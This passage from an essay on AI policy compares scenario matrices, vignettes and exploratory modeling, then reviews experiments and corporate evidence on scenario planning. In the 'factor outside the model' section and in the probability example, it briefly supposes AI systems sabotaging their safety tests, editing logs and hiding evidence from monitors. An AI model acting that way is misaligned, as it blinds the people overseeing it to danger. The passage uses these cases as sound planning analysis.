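The first team builds a scenario matrix by crossing T and C. It still has to decide, in each of the four cells, whether models are open and whether a warning comes. The team finds it coherent that a fast takeoff goes with closed models and a slow one with open models, and that states cooperate if they have had a warning and not otherwise.

Both beliefs are reasonable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that states may encourage open models up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced ones as national security assets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation becomes realistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race, and an early warning might well make those risks clear to them.

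The second team writes four disjoint vignettes. The first team would have rejected every one of them.

| Set | Future (TOCW) | In words | Policies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 1011 | Fast, closed, cooperation, warning | None |
| Matrix | 1000 | Fast, closed, no cooperation, no warning | Waiting |
| Matrix | 0111 | Slow, open, cooperation, warning | None |
| Matrix | 0100 | Slow, open, no cooperation, no warning | Licensing |
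| Vignettes | 1100 | Fast, open, no cooperation, no warning | All three |
| Vignettes | 0101 | Slow, open, no cooperation, warning | Licensing |
| Vignettes | 1010 | Fast, closed, cooperation, no warning | Waiting |
| Vignettes | 0011 | Slow, closed, cooperation, warning | None |

In the matrix, waiting and licensing each fail once, and response capability never fails. This is exactly right for waiting and licensing, which each fail in a quarter of all futures. But response capability fails when a fast takeoff is combined with open models, and the matrix doesn't include this failure because the team ruled that combination out.

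The team may be right about what usually happens, but it is wrong to assume that this always happens. *Beyond the Binary* also expects increasingly capable open models to keep coming, and notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek mainly pursue open strategies. A company like that could release its best model before its government decided to treat the model as a security asset.

The same problem has arisen in climate research. *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence-Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios* reports on 33,750 simulated futures that mix the assumptions of the field's standard reference scenarios. The usual way of choosing reference scenarios missed futures that matter for policy, often ones that combined optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. One such group paired the rapid income growth of one reference scenario with the poor crop yields of another. More people could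 afford meat, and farmers cleared more land to produce it, so a high carbon price did relatively little to limit warming.

### Four unlike vignettes

The vignettes show the weakness in response capability, which fails in 1100, but they exaggerate it. One failure in four vignettes suggests a failure rate of 25%, twice the true rate of 12.5%, and the vignettes also double the failure rates of the other two policies. Any set of four would have given the wrong rate for response capability, because a failure rate based on four vignettes can only be a multiple of 25%.

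The cause of the failure is also unclear. Response capability fails in 1100 and works in the other three vignettes, which fits nine explanations. Perhaps it fails whenever models are open and there is no warning, or whenever takeoff is fast and states don't cooperate. A ministry that believed the second explanation might spend its money on negotiating a treaty, but response capability also fails in 1110, where states do cooperate.

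The vignettes can't separate these explanations because they contain pairings of their own. Across the four vignettes, there is a warning exactly when takeoff is slow, and models are open exactly when states don't cooperate. The writers never adopted these pairings as rules, and they might not notice them unless they put the stories in a table like the one above.

### Why one set caught the weakness

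The two sets are equally good by the distance measure used to choose vignettes. Any two futures in the same set differ in at least two factors, and no set of four futures can do better.

Spreading the futures out helps surprisingly little here. Four futures drawn at random would include at least one of the two failures 45% of the time:

1 − C(14,4)/C(16,4) = 1 − 1001/1820 = 0.45

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k futures from n. There are 228 sets of four in which any two futures differ in at least two factors, and exactly half of them include a failure. The choice of axes isn't to blame either. If the first team had kept its matrix but tossed coins to decide whether models were open and whether a warning came, it would have had a 44% chance of finding the weakness.

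The scenario team's actual chance of finding the weakness was zero, because it had ruled out fast takeoffs combined with open models. The vignette writers hadn't ruled out that combination, so they had a chance, but they were also somewhat lucky. Another set of vignettes that was just as spread out could have missed the weakness.

### All sixteen futures

The third team tests every policy in all 16 futures, which is exploratory modeling on a very small scale. Response capability fails only in 1100 and 1110. Starting from 1100, the team can see what happens when one factor changes:

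| Change to 1100 | Resulting future | Response capability |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is slow | 0100 | Works |
| Frontier models are closed | 1000 | Works |
| States cooperate | 1110 | Fails |
| A warning comes | 1101 | Works |

The policy therefore fails when takeoff is fast, models are open and there is no warning. Cooperation does not affect whether this policy fails, though it does determine whether licensing works. The failure rule has perfect coverage (it includes every failure) and perfect density (it includes no successes).

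The vignette writers could have found the same rule by rewriting their worst story four times, changing one factor each time. That would have brought their total to eight stories, half as many as the third team tested. The rewrites would have explained the failure they had found but wouldn't have ruled out others.

Mengesha and colleagues tried covering every combination by hand on a real problem. For each of four kinds of AI crisis (loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats), they crossed three yes-or-no axes to get eight scenarios. They then rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario.

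Mengesha and colleagues covered every combination of their declared axes, but they still had to use judgment. When several scenarios fit the same combination, they chose the more severe one, and they warn that undeclared dimensions could bias the set. The work was also slow, and a shortage of person-hours stopped them after they had rated 13 of 65 capabilities.

### A factor outside the model

Suppose an AI system can sabotage the monitoring meant to detect it, so that evidence of danger exists but the ministry never sees it. None of the 16 futures includes this case, so under the third team's rule, response capability always works when there is a warning.

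Adding sabotage as a fifth yes-or-no factor gives 32 futures. If sabotage cancels the benefit of a warning, response capability fails in 6 of them. The old rule identifies four of these failures but misses the two in which takeoff is fast, models are open and the AI has hidden the warning the ministry is waiting for. Waiting now fails in 12 futures and licensing still fails in 8, so response capability remains the best of the three.

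A vignette writer might have thought of this without a model, by imagining an engineer who finds that an AI has been editing the logs. An earlier vignette in which an AI sabotaged its safety tests is similar. The story would reveal the gap in the plan, but the ministry would still have to work out which other conditions matter.

A plan for the right kind of crisis can still fail if it omits a single factor. According to Mengesha and colleagues, pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19, which made the response ineffective.

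Modelers can sometimes add a factor from outside the model when the model can't represent it. In *Building SSPs for climate policy analysis*, Rozenberg, Guivarch and colleagues (2014) used an economic model that couldn't represent inequality within countries because it treated consumers as one representative person. They considered inequality too important to leave out, so they combined each of 143 model runs with two alternative assumptions, that the poorest fifth's share of income would rise by a third by 2090 or fall by a third, and got 286 scenarios.

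Inequality was one of the factors that best explained how hard it would be to limit climate change and adapt to it. But the added factor didn't affect the rest of the model, so the runs couldn't show, for example, inequality slowing growth. Sabotage might be harder to add this way, since an AI that can hide from monitors would probably change how companies and governments behave too.

### Whether to buy a hedge

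Response capability is the preferred option under all three methods, so the ministry can start building it without settling which method is best. The methods lead to different conclusions about whether the ministry needs a hedge, such as standing authority and equipment to isolate networks and data centers without waiting for a warning.

Suppose the hedge costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 whenever response capability would otherwise fail. The matrix shows no failures, so there the hedge looks like a waste of money. If the ministry gives every future in a set equal weight, the hedge is worth an average of 5 units across the vignettes and 2.5 across the original 16 futures, and either figure justifies buying it.

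But the ministry may not think that all 16 futures are equally likely. Suppose that a fast takeoff and the absence of a warning each have a probability of 50% and are independent, and let q be the chance that frontier models are open if takeoff is fast. The hedge is worth buying if

0.5 × 0.5 × q × 20 > 1

which means q must be above 20%. If the first team thinks that 90% of fast takeoffs would involve closed models, then q is 10% and the team is right not to buy the hedge. Its conclusion would be correct, but nobody could tell from the matrix that it depended on this number. Allowing for sabotage makes the hedge more attractive. If sabotage is as likely as not, q only needs to be above about 13%.

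The real pilot also separated broadly useful capabilities from those needed only in existential scenarios. The latter were all forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, but containment of deployed models ranked first when only decisive capabilities counted. Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative because their own team assigned the ratings and nobody rated any capability more than twice.

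### How much the example depends on its design

The agreement on response capability is partly guaranteed, because response capability fails only in futures where waiting also fails. No choice of futures could make waiting look better. Licensing, however, would come out ahead in about 12% of random sets of four futures. Rankings also mostly stayed the same across scenario sets in the lake study by McPhail and colleagues, where the scores depended more on how the scenarios covered the range of possibilities than on how many there were. But the smallest sets in that study had 20 scenarios, so it is weak evidence about sets of four.

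The example also can't show how often a matrix misses a weakness in practice. Its matrix misses one because the invented beliefs happen to exclude the only futures where the weakness appears. Other beliefs would not have excluded them, and with a different failure rule the vignettes could have missed the weakness instead.

This comparison is also unfair to vignettes because it reduces each one to four digits. A real vignette would describe the teams arriving to find thousands of copies already running, and a reader might see the cause without further tests.

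The example also makes exploratory modeling look better than it would in practice, because a real ministry wouldn't have the failure rules. Someone would have to work them out from a model of how companies, governments and AI systems behave. If that model were built on the false assumption that the teams could always contain open models, response capability would succeed in all 16 runs, and the third team would be as confident as the first.

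## Do scenarios improve judgment in experiments?

The ministry in the invented example noticed every failure in its scenarios and weighed each one sensibly. Real officials might ignore the failures in the same scenarios or greatly overestimate how likely they are. Researchers have tested how scenarios affect judgment by giving some people scenarios and others a forecast, another planning tool or nothing, then comparing their answers.

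Few experiments have tested whether scenarios improve judgment. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. The experiments also measure different things. Scenarios might lead people to consider a wider range of futures, to hold better calibrated beliefs (so that events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time) or to choose better policies. An improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others. Someone who says that superhuman AI could arrive at any time from next year on, or never, is considering a wide range of futures, but a ministry can't choose a policy from that range alone.

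### Choosing a policy

In the most direct test of policy choice, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a fishery management strategy that met several objectives under a lot of uncertainty. Participants explored the options with a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often than those who saw forecasts.

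The two groups had explored the options in similar ways, so the scenarios seem to have changed the choice without widening the search. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the scenario group paying more attention to the worst futures. This is good evidence for scenarios if the decision calls for caution. But concentrating on the worst case shifts the criterion from the average toward maximin, which can mean giving up a lot in every other future. Concentrating on the worst case also helps only if the bad future is in the set, and it wasn't in the matrix team's set in the invented example.

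According to the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the researchers originally planned a more ambitious test. They would leave the best strategy, an adaptive one, off the initial list and see whether scenarios helped people invent it. Inventing a strategy is closer to what legislators do when they amend a law, but the main published result concerns which strategies people chose.

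Experts also seem to become more interested in flexible policies. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes one-day workshops for three American transport agencies, which used a coherent scenario set built from axes. The agencies invited executives, planners and other specialists to help choose investments for the next 30 years. At one workshop, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure.

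Before the workshop, 65% of participants' recommendations were for the least flexible strategy. That share fell to 50% after they had worked with several scenarios. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%, and support for the most flexible rose from 7% to 11%.

The agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so there was no control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effect. The questionnaire also identified which strategies were more flexible, which may have suggested the expected answer. The statistical test treated 351 recommendations from 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A flexible policy also isn't necessarily robust, since it may depend on a warning that never comes.

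A business game with a known right answer avoids some of these problems. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) describes an experiment in which players had to change strategy partway through a game to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player's old strategy had worked very well.

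Phadnis and colleagues found a similar pattern at a workshop for an ocean port. After working with one scenario, experts changed 37% of the judgments they had been certain about and 76% of the rest. Part of that gap arises because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. Still, scenarios may be least helpful to a minister who has spent ten years successfully defending light regulation.

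*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) used a larger sample of 252 graduate management students, randomly assigned to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, so the improvement in quality may only mean that they felt better about them.

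### When opposing scenarios do harm

People can be quite wrong about whether scenarios have helped them. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019, *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*) gave 68 business students charts of 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand and divided a limited production capacity among the products. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language.

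Demand in the charts varied at random around 125 units, so the best possible forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Average chance of meeting demand for a product | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Mild pair | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
| Strong pair | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

Both pairs of scenarios raised the forecast error by about 40%, and the worse forecasts led to worse production decisions. The students seem to have concentrated on whichever scenario matched the latest week and discounted the other. For the less volatile products, forecasts rose by about 11 units without scenarios and 15 with them for every 10 units that the latest demand was above its average. Yet students rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

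This was a harsh test because the scenarios contained no real information about demand, and a sensible forecaster would have ignored them. Planners facing deep uncertainty don't have 20 weeks of clean data, so they have more to gain from a good scenario. But the same bias could easily affect them. A minister who reads scenarios of fast and slow AI progress just after an impressive new model comes out may believe the fast one too readily, and might have favored the slow one after a summer without major releases.

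Seeing one scenario can also distort people's judgments about another. In two experiments from *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario was true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposing scenario. That shouldn't happen, because the consequences of one scenario don't depend on which others have been written.

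Disjoint vignettes have this problem too. Planners can rewrite one vignette without changing the others, but readers may then judge the unchanged ones differently. The transport workshops guarded against this by having each expert work on one scenario in a separate group and judge the investments before hearing about the other scenarios.

### Wider ranges and better calibration

Much of the early research examined whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. When people give a range that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the range is usually too narrow. Scenarios might widen it by reminding people of what could go wrong.

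The two best-known experiments found opposite effects on confidence. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's market share, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities five decades ahead, including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only the later experiment had a control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject.

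Working with several scenarios barely changed experts' average confidence. At the port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgments about possible investments, but their average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. There was also no overall change in a workshop at a state transport department. Opinions moved in both directions, and the changes mostly canceled out.

The changes did tend to follow the scenarios, though. When the experts in a scenario group had voted an investment useful in their scenario, 63% of the changed judgments about it became more favorable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. This is partly circular, because the same experts cast the votes and changed their judgments. But the researchers had assigned experts to scenarios at random, so an agency that relied on a single scenario would have received advice that depended on which one it used. That is a decent argument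 for using several, whether or not they share axes.

Goodwin and colleagues came closer to testing calibration, because they had generated the demand data and knew how much it varied. Nearly all the students underestimated the variation, with only 6 of 408 estimates too high, and scenarios made no significant difference. Schoemaker's wider ranges may have been better calibrated, but width alone can't show this, because widening a range that is already wide enough makes its calibration worse.

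If the aim is only to get people to consider more extreme futures, changing one word in the instructions may be enough. The standard instructions for a scenario matrix ask for two outcomes on each axis that are extreme "yet still plausible". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of the forces that affect British house prices and coronavirus deaths in England. They gave everyone a current figure and asked for a high and a low future value that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising".

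For house prices, the range between the high and low values averaged about £76,000 with "probable", £91,000 with "plausible" and £193,000 with "surprising". The "surprising" range was 0.66 standard deviations wider than the "plausible" one, which is a fairly large effect. For coronavirus deaths, the same difference was 0.29 standard deviations, and the very wide spread of answers suggests that a few huge guesses had a lot of influence. "Plausible" and "probable" produced similar ranges, with a small difference for house prices and no significant one for deaths.

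A team that asks its experts for plausible dates for superhuman AI may get little more than their forecasts back. It isn't very remarkable that people give more extreme numbers when asked for surprising ones, and the experiment didn't test whether those numbers led to better policies. But a team that tests only dates within the range of current opinion will miss failures outside it, and asking for surprising dates is an easy way to widen the range.

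Scenario planning may also change how people prefer to make decisions. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found a shift toward more intuitive styles among participants in four companies. This shift helps if their intuitions are good, but intuitions about AI may be poor because it has few precedents.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

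Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI company's engineers reveal next year that a model has sabotaged its safety tests. If they do, there is a 40% chance that the government orders the company to stop training. If they don't, there is still a 5% chance of a stop order for some other reason. Then:

- Sabotage comes to light and the government issues a stop order: 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%
- The government issues a stop order for any reason: 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 8.5%

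The first statement can't be more likely than the second, because the second is true in every future where the first is. In general, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is never more than P(A). But many people find the first statement more believable because it explains why the order happened. Rating a combination of events as more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

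Specialists make this mistake too. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability.

Tversky and Kahneman also described a "simulation heuristic", in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. A good scenario writer makes a future easy to imagine by adding details, but each detail lowers the scenario's true probability. If the company in the example would sue half the time, the version with a lawsuit has a probability of 2%, though it may well be the most convincing.

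The related "unpacking effect" appears when people divide a possibility into several stories. Someone might give a stop order a 10% chance, then give 5% each to stop orders that follow sabotage, a theft, an accident and a request from an ally. If only one of these could happen, the total is 20%. Either figure could be the mistaken one, since the person may have forgotten about theft the first time. But when the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures add up to more than 100%, at least one must be too high.

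In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on scenario exercises with experts on Canada and Japan. After the experts had broken down the possible futures into more specific stories, their probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among the open-minded experts he called "foxes", apparently because being able to imagine many futures made it harder for them to dismiss any. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters.

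A coherent scenario set has a safeguard against this. If the cells of a matrix cover every possibility and don't overlap, their probabilities must add up to 100%, so a team that gives each of four cells a 40% chance can see that it has made a mistake. The story written for a cell is still much less likely than the cell, which contains many other stories. Vignettes can overlap, since a theft and a bankruptcy could happen in the same year, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100% without any mistake. Planners therefore have to check each vignette separately by multiplying the probabilities of its main steps, as in the calculation above.

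This matters only once planners move from looking for failures to deciding what to spend on fixing them. In the previous section's first calculation, the hedge was worth buying if frontier models had more than a 20% chance of being open during a fast takeoff. If the true chance is 10% but a vivid vignette makes it feel like 25%, the ministry buys a hedge that isn't worth its price.

Schoemaker thought scenarios widened people's ranges because a good story made extreme outcomes seem more likely. This bias might then be useful, since it would partly correct another error. Later evidence is mostly against this explanation. The 2023 article by Derbyshire and colleagues reports that neither the transport workshops nor their own experiment reproduced the effect. The workshops were a fairly indirect test, since they measured experts' confidence in a recommendation rather than the width of their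 ranges.

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare scenario sets built on shared axes with disjoint vignettes. The transport workshops used only a shared-axis set, and the students in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment read only opposing pairs. Parker and colleagues have done some testing of scenario discovery, but the claim that one way of choosing scenarios exposes more failures than another rests on arguments and worked examples.

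Derbyshire and colleagues argue that a high-quality experiment would randomly select participants from the people who normally do scenario planning and randomly assign them to groups. They don't think any study has done both. This is hard to do inside one company because managers who have used the scenarios will talk to those who haven't. Researchers have therefore relied on students, who rarely make decisions of this kind. Online volunteers are easier to find, but they usually work alone, while scenario planning is a group activity. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest running an experiment inside one company and then repeating it in several others.

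For AI policy, researchers could give groups of officials the same draft law and the same number of hours to amend it. They would randomly assign each group a scenario matrix or a set of vignettes to use. Independent judges would then test each amended law against futures that none of the groups had seen. The choice of futures could decide the result, since futures drawn from the matrix's axes would favor the matrix and strange one-off events would favor the vignettes. The judges would need to include both kinds and should report the scores for each separately.

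Members of a group influence one another, so each group counts as roughly one observation. Testing two methods with twenty groups of five each would take 200 officials. That is a lot, but RAND has already filled more than 200 places in its crisis exercises.

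## What have companies gained from scenario planning?

Companies have used scenarios for more than fifty years to decide where to invest their own money, so they have more at stake than students in an experiment. Shell is the famous example because its planners supposedly foresaw the crisis of October 1973, when oil-producing countries cut output and the price of oil quadrupled. *The Man Who Saw the Future* (Kleiner, 2003), a popular account, credits scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of that crisis, the price shock of 1979 and the market's collapse in 1986.

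### What Shell's planners presented

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team, described its work in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). His first experiment, at Shell's French subsidiary, used a two-by-two matrix to cross the supply of natural gas (large or small) with France's oil regulations (unchanged or liberalized). He found that combining obvious uncertainties like these produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. The four scenarios developed for the whole group in 1971 were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top managers couldn't see what to do with them.

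The team then studied what each oil exporter would want. Saudi Arabia couldn't usefully spend the money it would earn by meeting the forecast demand, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would shrink relative to its output, giving it a reason to raise prices and perhaps produce less. The team became convinced that supply would fall short of demand, but didn't know when.

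In September 1972, the planners presented six scenarios in two families. The three scenarios in the first family all had supply disrupted by 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate prices, but differed in how the world responded. In the second family, there was enough energy. Those scenarios were mainly meant to show managers what they had to believe if they expected business as usual.

One of Shell's scenarios needed "three miracles". Exploration had to succeed everywhere, exporters had to run down their reserves for money they couldn't use, and no war or accident could create a need for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3³ = 2.7%.

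### What managers did with it

Shell's top managers extended scenario planning to more of the company and decided to warn governments. They also asked the main refining and marketing subsidiaries to test their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios and one of the others. In 1973, the planners added "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. This is close to a proper test of robustness, though Wack doesn't give the results.

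Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centers acted on the 1972 scenarios. The oil embargo convinced the remaining doubters. Wack argues that the scenarios then helped managers around the world understand the crisis in the same way and adapt faster. This is plausible, but the article doesn't compare Shell's response with its rivals'.

*A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) gives a less flattering account. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and joined the scenario team, reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, while Jefferson had privately guessed $10–12, which proved about right. Wack presents "the Rapids", an image of the turbulence ahead, as part of the successful 1973 scenarios. Jefferson dates the term to October 1974, a year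 after the embargo. The idea may be older than the term, but if Jefferson is right, Wack's account makes the early work look more finished than it was.

The scenarios also contributed to an expensive mistake. In the 1971 work, coal and nuclear power played a much larger role, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a nuclear reactor. Shell gave up its stake in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

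Jefferson also disputes the claim about 1979. In March 1976, Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran's opponents would eventually overthrow him, but only one colleague on the team agreed. A scenario book from June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Like Wack, Jefferson judges his own record favorably. The $6.15 figure is stronger evidence than the hunch because it comes from a document written at the time.

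The gains Jefferson describes came mostly from stopping investments. In 1981, for example, he used a scenario called "Hard Times", in which oil prices rose and then fell, to talk refinery planners out of expanding. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios when they set the company's strategy. One described a deregulated, globalized market, very different from UPS's market in 2001, and it convinced them to invest in retail locations.

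In both cases, managers acted because they believed one scenario, much as they might have acted on a good forecast. Neither account shows that they chose a policy because it worked across the whole set of scenarios. Believing one scenario helps if it is the right one, but if it is wrong it can lead to a bad investment, as it did with Shell's investment in nuclear power.

Historians disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, questions whether they contributed directly to Shell's financial success and argues that business publishing created much of the legend. Kleiner also ghostwrote two of the other leading accounts, including Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*, and former Shell planners assembled the public archive on the scenarios.

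Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, accepts much of this criticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence Shell. British government records suggest the scenarios influenced ministers too. But other oil companies also warned governments of shortages, so Shell's foresight may have come more from knowing the oil business than from its planning method.

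### Do companies that plan more perform better?

One company's experience can't show whether scenarios usually help, and the evidence from larger samples is thin. In a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, companies that used scenario planning grew faster, earned a higher return on capital and were more profitable. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the design can't rule out the reverse explanation, that stronger companies are more likely to take up scenario planning. Profitable companies can more easily afford a planning department, for example.

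Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to get around this by measuring planning first and performance later. In 2008, they surveyed managers at large European companies about "corporate foresight", which includes watching for new technologies, thinking through their consequences and experimenting with new products. They got usable answers from 83 of the 467 companies they had invited. They scored how much foresight each company practiced and how much it needed, given how complex and volatile its market was, and sorted the companies into four groups:

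- "Vigilant" companies practiced as much as they needed (36%).
- "Neurotic" companies practiced more than they needed (16%).
- "Vulnerable" companies fell one level short on a four-level scale, and companies "in danger" fell at least two levels short (48% together).

Rohrbeck and Kum then looked up results for 2015, finding profit figures for 70 of the companies and stock-market values for 42. Vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 12% for the whole sample, and their market value had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25%. They made up 63% of the companies in the top fifth of their industries for profitability, but only 24% of those in the bottom fifth.

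This is better evidence than a snapshot, but the groups are small, and the 63% represents just ten companies. Rohrbeck and Kum counted any difference above 15% as significant instead of using a standard statistical test. The gap between 63% and 24% would probably pass such a test, but only narrowly.

They also checked whether well-run companies do everything better, including planning. In 2008, the most profitable companies were less prepared than the least profitable ones, which counts against that explanation. But it also means that some of the vigilant companies' rise in the rankings could be recovery, since companies often recover from a bad year whatever their planners do. Recovery alone wouldn't explain why so many reached the top.

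A more basic limit of the study is that its survey didn't cover whether companies used scenarios, let alone whether they built them from a matrix. All the companies practiced some form of foresight, so the study can't show how they would have done without any.

The neurotic companies' results suggest that more planning is not always better. Their market value fell by 6% on average, the worst result of any group. But if 16% of the 42 listed companies were neurotic, that average comes from about seven companies.

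### A management team that couldn't use its scenarios

Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, did something unusual for consultants and published an account of their own failure. They had run a scenario exercise for the nine senior managers of a large company they call Beta Co. Its strategy was failing, and its managers feared that new technology would eventually kill its main product. They explained what went wrong with a psychological theory by Irving Janis and Leon Mann, which can be reduced to four questions that people face in a hard decision:

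1. Is it risky to carry on as we are? If not, they carry on.
2. Is it risky to change? If not, they change.
3. Is there any real hope of finding something better? If not, they avoid the decision.
4. Is there time to look for it? If not, they panic, and if there is, they search carefully.

Beta Co's managers got stuck at the third question. They knew the danger before the exercise began. In an interview quoted in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008), one expected that "in 10 years from now we won't be here." But they were also afraid to change. Their latest attempt at a new business had gone badly, and one manager described the team as "talented amateurs" in the areas it might move into.

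People avoid a decision by putting it off, passing it to someone else or talking up the current plan, and Beta Co's managers did all three. One saw "no real rush to adapt". Another said the decision belonged to the board. A third hoped that Beta Co would become the only supplier of its old product, which would reduce the pressure to develop new ones.

On this theory, scenarios can make avoidance worse. They show managers vivid futures in which the business fails. If the exercise doesn't also produce an alternative the managers believe in, it only adds to the stress they are trying to escape. Hodgkinson and Wright add that the chief executive triggered group dynamics that strengthened the avoidance.

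Wright and colleagues later compared Beta Co with a company where scenarios had worked, and concluded that interviews beforehand can show whether managers are ready for the exercise. This check would be easy and useful, but they based it on two cases whose outcomes they already knew. A fair test would be to predict the results of new exercises. O'Keefe and Wright, in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, describe another failure, in which a chief executive kept the existing strategy despite strong pressure to change it.

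A simpler explanation for Beta Co is that the exercise wasn't good enough. Helping managers find a believable alternative is arguably part of the facilitators' job. George Wright co-wrote all three papers, and facilitators have a reason to blame the client.

### Why the published record looks too good

Hodgkinson and Wright warned that the lack of documented failures could mislead people who were thinking of using scenarios, and gave this as a reason to publish. For example, suppose that 100 companies try scenario planning, that it has no effect, and that 20 of them happen to thrive. If only those 20 give interviews about their planning, readers of the business press will find 20 successes and no failures.

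The people who assess scenario planning are often the people who do it. Wack and Jefferson were describing their own team. Oliver (2023) reflects on two of the author's earlier projects with organizations. Rohrbeck and Kum wrote the foresight study. Rohrbeck had worked on corporate foresight at Deutsche Telekom, and Kum was a manager at the consulting firm Deloitte who had helped clients set up scenario analysis. The business school EDHEC reported that the Association of Professional Futurists named their paper its most significant work of 2018. These ties don't make the findings false, and insiders know things that outsiders can't, but an independent evaluator would have less reason to see a success.

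Reviews of the field have been fairly critical. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, write that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but rarely supports this with robust evidence. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 evaluative studies and also noted a shortage of research. It added that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they are irrelevant, lack support or ignore how an institution works. Negative results sometimes appear, as in *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, which reports no significant change in how agile participants thought their organization was.

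The corporate record therefore gives little support to any particular way of building a scenario set. It does contain a few good examples of scenarios changing a decision. Shell's team developed its best-known set by studying what oil exporters wanted, after trying a matrix and finding it disappointing.

### What carries over to AI strategy

A company can survive a bad bet by leaving the market, as Shell did with its reactor. Its investors can also own shares in other companies that bet differently. A society can't leave a future where AI has gone badly wrong, so it has more reason than a company to choose a policy that holds up across many futures rather than bet on the most persuasive one.

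Company results also partly measure success against rivals. Only a fifth of companies can be in the top fifth of their industry, however well they all plan. A ministry needs to know whether its policy makes the whole country better off, which rankings can't show.

Shell's "three miracles" scenario would transfer well to AI policy. A minister who wants to wait before creating emergency powers over AI developers could list everything that has to go right: a clear warning arrives, it leaves enough time to pass a law, the government can hire inspectors quickly, and companies obey. If each has an independent 70% chance, the chance of all four happening is only 24%. A minister who thinks the real chances are higher would have to say which ones and why.

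Beta Co suggests giving officials a workable option along with the bad news. Frightening scenarios of rapid AI progress may lead a ministry to commission another review or decide that the problem belongs to another department. A draft law and a budget would at least give the ministry something to choose.

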